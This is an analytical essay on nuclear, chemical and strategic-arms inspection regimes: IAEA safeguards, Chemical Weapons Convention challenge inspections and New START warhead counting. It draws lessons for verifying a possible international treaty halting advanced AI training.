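In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field visits in 191 states, according to a video the agency showed in Vienna in November 2026, summarized in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, up from 1,768 images in 2023. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by one of the agency's safeguards evaluators, gives the number of states under safeguards as 192.

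In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 field visits to over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, were in force in 182 states that year, and 137 of those states also had an Additional Protocol. By mid-2025, 138 states had both, according to the IAEA.

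The roughly three thousand visits in 2023 average about 16 for each state, but the number varies widely, because a country with one hospital laboratory needs far less attention than one with a large nuclear industry. The visits took 14,302 days in the field, or between four and five days each. Most of this is the old auditing work. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counted only 183 complementary accesses among that year's 3,011 field visits, about 6%, and 140 the year before. If the share has stayed roughly the same, inspectors now use their stronger powers fewer than 200 times a year worldwide.

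Most of the thousands of nuclear inspections that have disturbed nobody's liberty were visits to measure declared uranium at known sites. They are a good precedent for inspecting registered data centers, but weaker evidence that a search for secret projects would be harmless. Such a search would be more like complementary access, which inspectors have used much less. That experience still isn't negligible, because a couple of hundred visits a year over two decades would come to several thousand. The power can also deter cheating even when inspectors seldom use it.

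The agency also tries to limit its visits. For each state, its staff work out the routes by which the government could obtain material for a bomb and how long each would take. They give the most attention to routes a state could complete in two years or less, especially those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states, and it expected the average number of visits a year to stay the same or fall in almost all of them. This suggests that the agency is not bent on expanding its reach, although a tight budget also explains some of the restraint.

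The extra access changes what the agency is willing to conclude. In 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in just over half of the states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol (75 of 137), including Morocco for the first time. In 61 others, it was still looking for signs of undeclared activity and could vouch only for declared material. The same limit applied to 31 states without a protocol, where it had no comparable way to look for undeclared activity.

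### States that said no

A state can refuse an Additional Protocol, but once one is in force, some changes bind the state without its further consent. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the lists of equipment and manufacturing activities that states must report, and its amendments take effect four months later. The board cannot use this power to create new kinds of inspection, and if it broadens the definition of nuclear material, the change applies only to states that accept it. MIRI's draft treaty would give the head of an AI agency a similar power, but the board's power is slower and narrower, and it is held by a group of governments.

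In March 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had more than one nuclear facility and no Additional Protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since adopted a protocol. Brazil, a democracy that enriches uranium, has not, and its case suggests that states may refuse inspections for reasons other than cheating. Its 2008 National Defense Strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. India has a similar complaint but, unlike Brazil, is not a party to the treaty.

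Brazil has refused the protocol but is still subject to inspection under the older, ordinary agreement. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a new system of surveillance and physical safeguards, such as seals, for a Brazilian dry storage facility. Neither the IAEA nor another state has forced Brazil to accept the protocol, which is strong evidence that the legal right to refuse it is real.

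Making the protocol voluntary also leaves a serious gap. It attracts states with little to hide or little nuclear industry, and a government planning a bomb can stay out without breaking any rule. Nuclear safeguards can tolerate some of this because the ordinary inspections continue and a bomb program usually takes years. A halt on advanced AI could tolerate much less, because if one of the few countries with enough chips to train a leading model declined the intrusive part of the treaty, the consent of a hundred others would hardly matter.

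Another gap affects some small states. An old arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material suspends the agency's right to carry out inspections there. The board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and offered a revised version, but thirteen states still had the original in June 2025. The agency has evidently been unable to make them change, and it no longer draws any conclusion about them.

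### The American exclusion

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept the whole Additional Protocol or none of it, but the five recognized nuclear powers may each choose which measures to accept. During the negotiations, China and Russia agreed only to measures connected with their dealings with states without nuclear weapons, while the United States offered to accept all the measures.

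The American protocol, which entered into force in January 2009, has a large exception. It does not apply where it would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides for itself what falls under this exclusion. It can also use managed access, which still gives inspectors enough evidence to answer their question, whereas the exclusion may keep them from ever learning that there was a question to ask.

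The national security exclusion preserves American sovereignty, because a country that can refuse access to any site on security grounds gives up very little control over its territory. For the same reason, inspections subject to such an exclusion could not expose a secret weapons program. If Iraq's agreement had included one, Iraq could have used it to keep inspectors out of the buildings next to where they were working.

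But the United States has nuclear weapons openly and legally, so inspectors there aren't looking for a secret weapons program. For the five nuclear powers, the IAEA's annual conclusions cover only material in selected facilities that those governments have placed under safeguards. American participation is valuable mostly for other reasons. American reports of nuclear exports can help the agency check what other countries declare, and American companies accept some of the paperwork required of their foreign competitors. Rosenthal and colleagues think that the other states would never have approved the model text if the nuclear powers had refused to take part. If they are right, the American offer was a political concession to win the other states' consent, and the exclusion limited how much the United States gave up.

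So the American case is weak evidence of whether a great power would submit to a real search. Better evidence comes from the states without nuclear weapons that have accepted the full protocol. They cannot exclude a military base by declaring it important to national security. They can only insist on managed access or, for places away from declared nuclear activities, offer an alternative when they cannot let inspectors in. Many of them are rich democracies with armed forces and trade secrets to protect, and they have apparently found this tolerable.

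Inspectors under an AI treaty would most need access to the United States and China, but neither country has accepted the full safeguards required of states without nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty copied the national security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol, a government could move a forbidden training run into a defense ministry's data center and lawfully keep inspectors out. Managed access is the part of the protocol worth copying, but both countries would have to agree to it at sites they consider vital to their security.

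## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Neither the United States nor China accepts full nuclear safeguards, but both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose challenge inspections could in principle bring foreign inspectors into their most secret sites. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, provides the right to request such an inspection and makes no exception for military bases. The accused government may not refuse, even if it has never declared the site.

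The US government interprets the convention as allowing challenge inspections at a state's overseas bases and in any territory it occupies, because the state controls those places (*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Cuba could therefore demand an inspection of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The United States would be legally obliged to accept, according to Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

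In 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year once the convention took effect. By late 2021, more than 24 years after it took effect, no country had made one, according to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021). Bertha expects the first request to attract massive political and media attention, so any request made since 2021 is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

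### From "anywhere, any time" to a five-day wait

On April 18, 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The draft would have given inspectors unimpeded access to any place a government controlled. According to an article published by the U.S. Army, people came to associate the American position with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". Soviet commentators accused Washington of making the proposal in order to wreck the talks.

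After Bush became president in 1989, his administration was slow to work out how challenge inspections should operate. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a joint draft on them, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, lists the retreat from "any time, anywhere" among the American concessions that sped up the negotiations. The brief is unreliable on dates, however. It dates the treaty's completion to September 1991, but negotiators were still discussing compromise drafts in 1992.

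American officials probably retreated because they realized what such inspections could expose at home. The clearest evidence concerns American law rather than secrets. Asada cites a 1994 letter from the US arms-control agency to show that American negotiators insisted on a clause that lets a government consider constitutional limits on searches when it decides how much access to give. The same paragraph of the treaty lets a government take measures to protect national security. In 1998 Congress went further and authorized the president to deny any inspection that might threaten the country's security interests. Using that power would break the convention, which contains no such right.

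### An accusation against Erehwon

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through an imaginary challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes their scenario. The United States suspects that a country called Erehwon is making nerve agent at a state-owned chemical complex. Erehwon has not declared any part of the complex. An American pediatrician has returned from Erehwon with a chemical worker's story about "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has intercepted a call in which two plant managers argue about missing ingredients for a defense ministry order, and infrared images show unusual work at night.

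In a hypothetical challenge inspection of a country called Erehwon, an American official gives the request to the director-general of the OPCW at 7:45 a.m. on Monday, July 1, with copies to the 41 members of its Executive Council. The request must specify the country, the airport where inspectors will arrive, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the evidence for it, and an American observer. The United States can withhold the site's exact location at first, as long as Erehwon learns it at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

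The council has until 7:45 p.m. to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. In this scenario the United States sits on the council and Erehwon does not, so the inspection would go ahead if ten other members declined to vote against it.

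Suppose the OPCW decides to send 30 inspectors, none of whom may be American or Erehwonian. Two airlines fly to Erehwon each day with ten free seats each, and no charter is available, so moving the whole team takes two days. The team lands at noon on Wednesday. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines after they arrive.

| Latest time | Hours after landing | What has to happen |
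|---|---|---|
| End of Tuesday, July 2 | 12 hours before | The OPCW tells Erehwon which site the inspectors will visit |
| End of Wednesday, July 3 | 12 | Erehwon starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Noon on Thursday, July 4 | 24 | Erehwon accepts the boundary in the American request or proposes another |
| End of Thursday, July 4 | 36 | Erehwon brings the inspectors to the boundary |
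| End of Sunday, July 7 | 108 | Erehwon lets the inspectors inside |
| Noon on Thursday, July 11 | 192 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless Erehwon agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from the right to argue about the boundary. The American line must run at least ten meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Erehwon can propose a different line, but it has to enclose everything inside the American one. An obstructive government would therefore try to make the site bigger, which keeps inspectors farther from the suspected building and gives them more places to search. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach Erehwon's line, that line becomes final. By the 108-hour deadline, Erehwon must still give inspectors access to the area the United States asked about.

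While they wait, the inspectors may work in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the boundary, where they may test the air, soil and waste water and film the exits. They may also examine departing trucks, although Erehwon can restrict what they see. They may not search departing people or their private cars, so a worker could drive out with a folder of records. Until the inspectors reach the boundary, Erehwon keeps the exit log itself, which Asada calls "utterly meaningless" if the government wants to hide evidence.

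Erehwon has up to five days to clean up, counting the 12 hours' notice. Some arms-control experts think this delay matters less than it seems, because modern equipment can detect traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, the inspection's success depends mostly on whether the team can reach the vessel.

Erehwon might claim that the building also houses secret military electronics. Under managed access, Erehwon can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also ask the team to choose a certain number of rooms to inspect instead of seeing them all. If the building has 40 rooms and the inspectors pick ten at random, they have a 25% chance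 of finding a one-room laboratory and about a 70% chance of entering at least one room of a four-room laboratory. Good intelligence would improve their chances.

Erehwon must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers or closes off is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The convention forbids a government to use national security as a pretext for hiding a violation, but the inspectors cannot remove the cover themselves.

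A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return to its headquarters. Erehwon receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end and can point out confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version, due within 30 days, must assess how much access and cooperation the team received, so it records any obstruction even if the inspectors find no nerve agent. The Executive Council then considers whether Erehwon broke the convention and whether the United States abused its right to request an inspection. If the United States did, the council can consider making it pay some of the costs.

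The timetable is much shorter for a chemical plant that a government has declared. Inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and go in after a briefing of at most three hours. A government hiding a weapons program would do better to use an undeclared site, where it has four times as long before inspectors enter.

### Why nobody asks

The United States publicly accused Iran of holding chemical agents but did not request a challenge inspection. In 2000 it said that Iran possessed several thousand metric tons of chemical agent. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool". At the convention's review conference in 2003, the United States said that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had probably made some nerve agents too.

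Fear of retaliation explains this case well. Iran responded in 2003 by denying the charges and accusing the United States of violations of its own. If Iran had then requested an inspection, the United States would have had to open a site to inspectors or refuse under the 1998 law and break the convention. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why countries with few military secrets made no requests, since they had little to fear from a counter-request. They may have lacked the intelligence to support an accusation.

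A government requesting a challenge inspection must also supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, which may reveal to the suspected state how that information was obtained. Tucker lists this risk among the considerations that would influence whether and when a government requests an inspection.

An inspection that found nothing might also leave the accuser worse off. The public would tend to take the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser would find it harder to justify acting alone. Asada suspects that the United States would rather leave a country under suspicion than see inspectors appear to clear it. American negotiators had strongly opposed letting the OPCW's members rule on whether a violation had occurred. The final text requires the Executive Council only to "address any concerns" about a violation.

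A suspected state's powerful allies can do little to stop a challenge inspection, because stopping one takes 31 votes in the council. They can more easily block a response to the inspectors' findings. The council decides other matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block a response by withholding their support. The convention says that states "should, whenever possible" try consultation first, but that this does not affect their right to an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued, without support from that text, that a government must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests a challenge inspection.

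Consultation is easier than a challenge inspection. A government that receives a formal question about its compliance has ten days to answer, and several countries have settled their concerns this way. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW treated many early failures, such as missing declarations, as administrative problems and sent help instead of making accusations. This explains why no country has requested a challenge inspection over paperwork, but not why none has requested one over a suspected stockpile of nerve agent.

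The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. Its inspectors have to wait for one government to accuse another, whereas nuclear inspectors can ask for complementary access on their own initiative. In a book reviewed by NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat nevertheless criticize the OPCW for not making full use of challenge inspections.

Another, more hopeful explanation is that governments comply because they know an inspection could come. Britain, which has long favored regular challenge inspections, thinks deterrence depends on governments seeing them happen reasonably often. India objected that "entering another's house" should not become "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". The deterrent clearly failed in Syria. It may have worked in other places, but nobody can count the weapons programs that governments decided not to start.

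### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American military strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. It declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, the last of which had left the country by June 2014. Reports of chemical attacks continued. One study documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government.

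On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack in the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they associated with Syria's chemical weapons, firing 76 missiles at a research center in Barzah. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They evidently knew which buildings they suspected, and at least twelve members of the Executive Council had supported the strikes, enough to keep the council from blocking a request.

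OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah twice without finding anything suspicious. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, in February 2017, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria a few days' notice at most and stationed inspectors at the exits. It might still have failed. Chlorine has many legal uses, so finding some in a laboratory would have proved little, and the Syrian government might have refused to let the inspectors in.

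Greengarden's answer to the danger of retaliation is less convincing. He expects that the Executive Council would have blocked a retaliatory request from Syria as frivolous. But blocking it would have taken 31 votes, the same requirement that makes a genuine request so hard to stop, and Syria had allies on the council too.

Governments also had a stronger tool than Article IX but did not use it. In 2013 the Executive Council instructed the OPCW's staff to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons program, unless the director-general considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The council kept no power to stop such an inspection. Because the instruction applied only to Syria, Syria could not have used it against its accusers, although it could still have made an ordinary challenge under Article IX. Fear of failure therefore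 explains why governments did not use the instruction better than fear of retaliation or the council's voting rules do. Trapp thinks that governments were worried about the political risks, and that a botched formal investigation could have damaged the convention's procedures.

The OPCW instead sent missions that the Syrian government had agreed to. One investigated reported attacks, and another examined gaps in Syria's declaration. They could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left them open to accusations of bias. The attack mission concluded that someone had probably used chlorine at Douma, but its mandate did not include identifying the attacker. The Assad government kept a good deal of practical sovereignty, and its victims suffered as a result. Despite the missions, it hid part of its arsenal, including the aerial bombs whose destruction the OPCW verified in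 2026.

### Routine inspections of the chemical industry

No challenge inspection has taken place, but OPCW inspectors regularly visit ordinary chemical companies. The organization budgeted for 132 industry inspections in 2002. Greengarden counts 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, or about 320 a year, but these include visits to weapons depots and destruction plants.

Inspectors visit private companies because many toxic chemicals and their ingredients have both peaceful and military uses, as Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. Substances such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, receive the closest scrutiny, and a government must declare any facility that makes more than 100 grams of them a year. For less dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk, the threshold is 30 metric tons. Governments also declare factories that make more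 than 200 tons a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tons if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The OPCW selects a limited number of these factories for inspection. Such factories are often small and flexible, which would make them relatively easy to convert to weapons production.

At the plant, inspectors compare what they see with what the government declared. They look at buildings and equipment, read records, talk to staff and may take photographs and samples. They generally do not try to account for every kilogram of a chemical the way nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Trapp, a chemist who helped develop the inspection procedures, says chemistry is poorly suited to such accounting, so the OPCW relies mostly on risk assessment and spot checks.

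The convention protects trade secrets partly by limiting what inspectors may look for. During a challenge inspection, they may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they must discard any irrelevant information they collect by accident. The details of their findings go into an appendix that stays with the OPCW's staff. For some declared plants, a written agreement sets out in advance where inspectors can move freely. The inspectors may not take instructions from any government, and outside laboratories that analyze their samples must follow the OPCW's confidentiality rules. Governments also send escorts, and a guide from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists protecting a plant's confidential information among their duties.

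These visits are good evidence that international inspectors can enter private businesses for decades without taking over an industry, though they still impose a burden. In 1989, Britain proposed an extra kind of inspection that a government could request without accusing anyone of a violation. Developing countries rejected it, partly because they did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites.

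Routine inspections also depend on honest declarations, so they can miss a factory that a government keeps secret. Until June 2020, governments also had no duty to declare Novichok nerve agents, which are among the deadliest chemicals, for routine inspection, although the convention had always banned them as weapons. The OPCW's members added them to the convention's lists of chemicals only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with one in Britain in 2018.

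### What an unused power can show

These 24 years do not show how a government behaves when foreigners search its secret site over its objections, or whether such searches would make the OPCW dangerously powerful. They do provide some evidence about a narrower fear, that hostile governments would use inspection requests to harass one another. Requests are easy to make and hard to block, and members include bitter enemies. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantánamo but did not demand an inspection there. This restraint is mildly reassuring. But if governments hold back because each fears being exposed in turn, violators are also less likely to be inspected.

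Brazil, India, Pakistan, the United States and several other countries have rehearsed challenge inspections on their own territory. After trials at British government sites, the British official John Walker concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the hosts prepared carefully. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious. These trials suggest managed access can work at secret sites, but the hosts had volunteered and presumably had no illegal weapons to hide. The teams were also small, with about ten people.

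Requests for challenge inspections might become less contentious if governments made them more often. Under a 1986 European agreement on military activities, a government had to state its doubts about another's compliance before it could inspect. By 1994 European governments had dropped the requirement, probably because inspections had become routine. Asada suggests that a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could start the practice by asking a friendly country for an inspection over some technical question. If an AI treaty relied on accusations, governments could be just as reluctant to make them, and a hidden training run could go ahead in the meantime. This is a reason to consider inspections that certain evidence would trigger automatically.

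## On-site inspections under New START

The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia gave each side a fixed right to inspect the other, whether or not it suspected a violation, so neither had to accuse the other first.

The closest contact came under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles and was still making a permitted one with a similar first stage. Article XI of the treaty therefore let the United States monitor the factory's gates continuously for thirteen years, and up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside the plant. No American factory posed the same problem, but Soviet inspectors got the same right at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for a banned American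 missile. They presumably learned less there than the Americans did at Votkinsk, even though they had the same right.

### The limits and how each side checked them

New START took effect in February 2011 and covered nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. It set three limits, which both sides met by February 2018:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers, meaning missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers, whether or not they were in use

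The third limit kept either side from building up a reserve of empty silos that it could quickly fill.

The 1991 START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, however many it actually carried, so the totals were far too high. The last exchange of data under that treaty, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Under New START, the two sides counted the warheads actually on each missile. They kept a fixed number only for bombers, which counted as one warhead each although some can carry 16 to 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

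Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and replaced it every six months. Between replacements, each side reported most changes within five days. Every missile and bomber carried a permanent serial number. Inspectors were no longer stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left it, so that American satellites could watch. Both sides promised not to blind or jam each other's satellites, which treaties call national technical means.

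Satellites, inspections and the database made up for one another's weaknesses. Satellites can count silos but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors can find that out, but only for one missile at a time. Findings from both could be checked against the figures in the database.

The treaty allowed two kinds of inspection. Each side could make up to ten Type One inspections a year at bases for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors checked the declared numbers and counted the warheads on one missile. It could make up to eight Type Two inspections a year at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, which held non-deployed missiles. Inspectors also used Type Two inspections to confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted weapons as it claimed, and that closed sites had stayed closed.

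The older treaty had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that New START's 18 were equivalent, because each Type One visit did work that had previously taken two visits. Inspectors also had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 sites in four former Soviet republics under the older treaty.

But the inspectors could visit only sites that a government currently declared or had declared in the past. They had no equivalent of complementary access or challenge inspections. If Russia had built a secret missile base, the United States would have had to find it with satellites or spies.

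### Counting the warheads on one missile

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, describes the inspection procedure in detail. An American inspection of a Russian base with missile silos would have gone roughly as follows.

The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors will land at one of two agreed airports. It does not have to name the base yet, although the choice of airport narrows the possibilities. Within four hours of landing, the team leader tells the Russian escorts in writing which base the team will inspect. Starting an hour later, no missile may leave the base, no silo door may open, and nobody may start adding or removing warheads. Russia has up to 24 hours after the base is named to bring the team there. Russia therefore has more than a day's warning of an inspection, but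 only about an hour to rearrange anything once it knows which base the team will visit.

At the base, the Russians hold a briefing of at most an hour and hand over the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The team leader chooses a missile to inspect only after receiving these numbers. A commander who has hidden extra warheads must therefore put a false number in writing before knowing which missile the inspectors will open. The team can also choose to inspect one silo that is supposed to be empty.

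The escorts drive the team to the chosen silo, and the inspectors confirm its location with a satellite navigation receiver that the Russians supply. They watch the door open from no more than 50 meters away and keep the rim of the silo in view while a Russian crew removes the front section, the part of the missile that holds the warheads. The crew may take this section to a closed room, which the inspectors search for other warheads before the crew uncovers the section. The inspectors can also guard or seal the exits.

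The crew prepares the front section out of the inspectors' sight. Each warhead travels inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The Russians may cover each cone to hide its design. The inspectors see the covers beforehand and can measure the rigid ones, which makes it hard to hide two cones under one cover. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at the covered cones from within five meters and count them. Afterward the team checks the room again, in case the crew removed and hid a cone.

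Suppose the Russians declared three warheads and the inspectors see four covered objects. If the Russians say the fourth is a decoy, they must satisfy the inspectors that it isn't nuclear, and may do so by measuring it with a neutron detector.

The team leader writes a factual report in English and Russian, and both sides sign it. The Americans can record anything they found ambiguous, and the Russians can add an explanation. If they still disagree, either government can raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body with no independent judge.

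The negotiators chose a unit that inspectors could count without learning much else, which made it possible to inspect some of the most secret objects either country owned. The inspectors do not learn how the warheads are built or how powerful they are. They also do not establish whether a cone contains a nuclear weapon, because the treaty counts cones with conventional warheads too.

### What random checks can catch

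If one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declared, inspectors who check ten random missiles a year from a force of several hundred have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation within a year. The chance that a single pick misses is 0.9, so the chance that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 35%. After three years and thirty picks, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%.

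This assumes that every Type One inspection goes to a missile base or a submarine base, that each pick is independent and equally likely to be any missile in the force, and that the count is always right. Real inspections were less random because the team chose a base first and then a missile there. It could return to no more than two bases in the same year, so a base it had just visited was less likely to be inspected again. Inspectors also could not inspect submarines at sea or mobile launchers on patrol. To limit this problem, the treaty let them go elsewhere without using up a visit if fewer than half of the missiles were present at a land-based missile base, or fewer than 30% at a submarine base.

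Random checks are much worse at finding small violations than large ones. If one missile in a hundred is misdeclared, ten random checks a year have about a 10% chance of finding one. This was tolerable for nuclear weapons because a few warheads beyond the limit of 1,550 would hardly change the military balance. If a single hidden project could defeat a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would need a much better chance of finding it.

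The State Department counts 328 inspections by the two sides, all of them before the spring of 2020. Their combined quota was 36 a year, or 324 over nine years, so they used practically every visit the treaty allowed. Foreign officers entered nuclear bases about every ten days, and neither government treated it as a humiliation or an emergency. This is far better evidence about intrusive inspection of great powers than the American version of the Additional Protocol or the unused challenge inspections.

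### From a pandemic to a suspension

In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 but did not resume inspections. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. The treaty let either side temporarily exempt a base in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster or the base's use in a war elsewhere. In August 2022 Russia announced that it was exempting all of its sites.

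President Putin went further in February 2023 and suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia refused inspectors and also stopped sending data, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), Putin would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms-control talks.

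According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the treaty has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension "legally invalid". The United States had no court or inspectorate to appeal to, so it retaliated in kind by withholding the data update due that March and barring Russian inspectors from American bases. The State Department called withholding the data a "lawful countermeasure" in a statement quoted by Defense Daily.

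American satellites could still verify a good deal. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, thought each side could probably still check the limits of 700 and 800, but would find it harder to be confident about the limit of 1,550 warheads. The State Department's reports support this assessment. In three consecutive reports, it said that the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. In January 2025 the department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that there had been no large-scale violation.

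The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites the 2025 judgment, which the United States reached without inspections, as a sign of how capable satellites and other remote tools can be. That is fair, but the judgment is vague about the one number that inspections were designed to check, and the United States could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally accepted it.

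After that, there were rumors of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week. But Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits, according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*. Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would stay within the limits as long as Washington did.

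Nothing has replaced the New START inspections. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also set no timetable for the dialogue, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

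### What equality did for sovereignty

The United States and Russia wrote the inspection rules knowing that any freedom they gave their own inspectors would also apply to the other side's. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* therefore put inspectors' movements under the control of escorts from the host country. The host could impound any equipment that it thought might serve a purpose other than inspection, and it used its own camera to take any photographs the inspectors wanted. Inspectors could speak to the base's staff only through their escorts, and could not publish what they learned unless both governments agreed.

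In other respects the rules favored the inspectors more than the IAEA's do. A state can turn away any inspector the IAEA proposes, but under New START it could object to an inspector only on a few grounds, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier breach of the inspection rules. If either government had made visits miserable for the other's inspectors, its own inspectors would soon have been treated the same way.

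Both countries gave up some practical sovereignty, since neither could keep the other's inspectors out of a declared base or stop them from seeing how many warheads a missile carried. But neither gained authority over the other, and there was no international agency that could have expanded its own powers. New START is therefore good evidence that intrusive inspection doesn't have to let outsiders rule the inspected state, one of the three routes to authoritarian control. The inspections were also strong enough to expose serious cheating at the bases visited, so weak inspections don't explain this result.

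The evidence comes from two countries with arsenals of similar size, however, and China has refused to join such an arrangement. The US Defense Department puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, far below the American or Russian total. On the day New START expired, a Chinese spokesperson said China would not join disarmament talks for the time being because its forces were not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia. According to Trump, the Chinese would stop their buildup only if the United States cut 2,000 weapons.

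Dodge and Hochberg expect the country that is behind in AI to welcome a treaty, because it would slow the leader. China's nuclear policy suggests that such a country may instead see a freeze as a way of keeping it behind. If China saw an AI agreement with the US that way, equal inspection rights would not persuade it to join unless the limits themselves also seemed fair.

### What easy exit did to durability

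Either side could leave New START on three months' notice, but neither did. Russia stopped the inspections without withdrawing, and the treaty then expired because its text allowed only one extension. The right to leave still mattered because it meant neither government had to fear being locked in, and it probably made the treaty easier to approve. Even with that right, the US Senate took eight months to consent, by 71 votes to 26.

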